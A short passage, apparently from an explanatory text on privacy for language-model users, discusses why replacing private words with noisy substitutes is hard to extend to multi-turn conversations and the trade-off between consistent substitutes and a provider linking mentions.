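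This works for a fixed list of numbers, but every message in a conversation can introduce new private words. *Ask in the Crowd* leaves conversations as an open problem for its method, because noise can turn the same word into different substitutes in different messages and confuse the model. Gu and colleagues also leave conversations to future work. A device could use the same substitute for a word throughout a conversation, which would keep the text consistent and stop the provider from averaging out the noise. But the provider could then link every mention of the hidden word and use the surrounding text to work out what it was.
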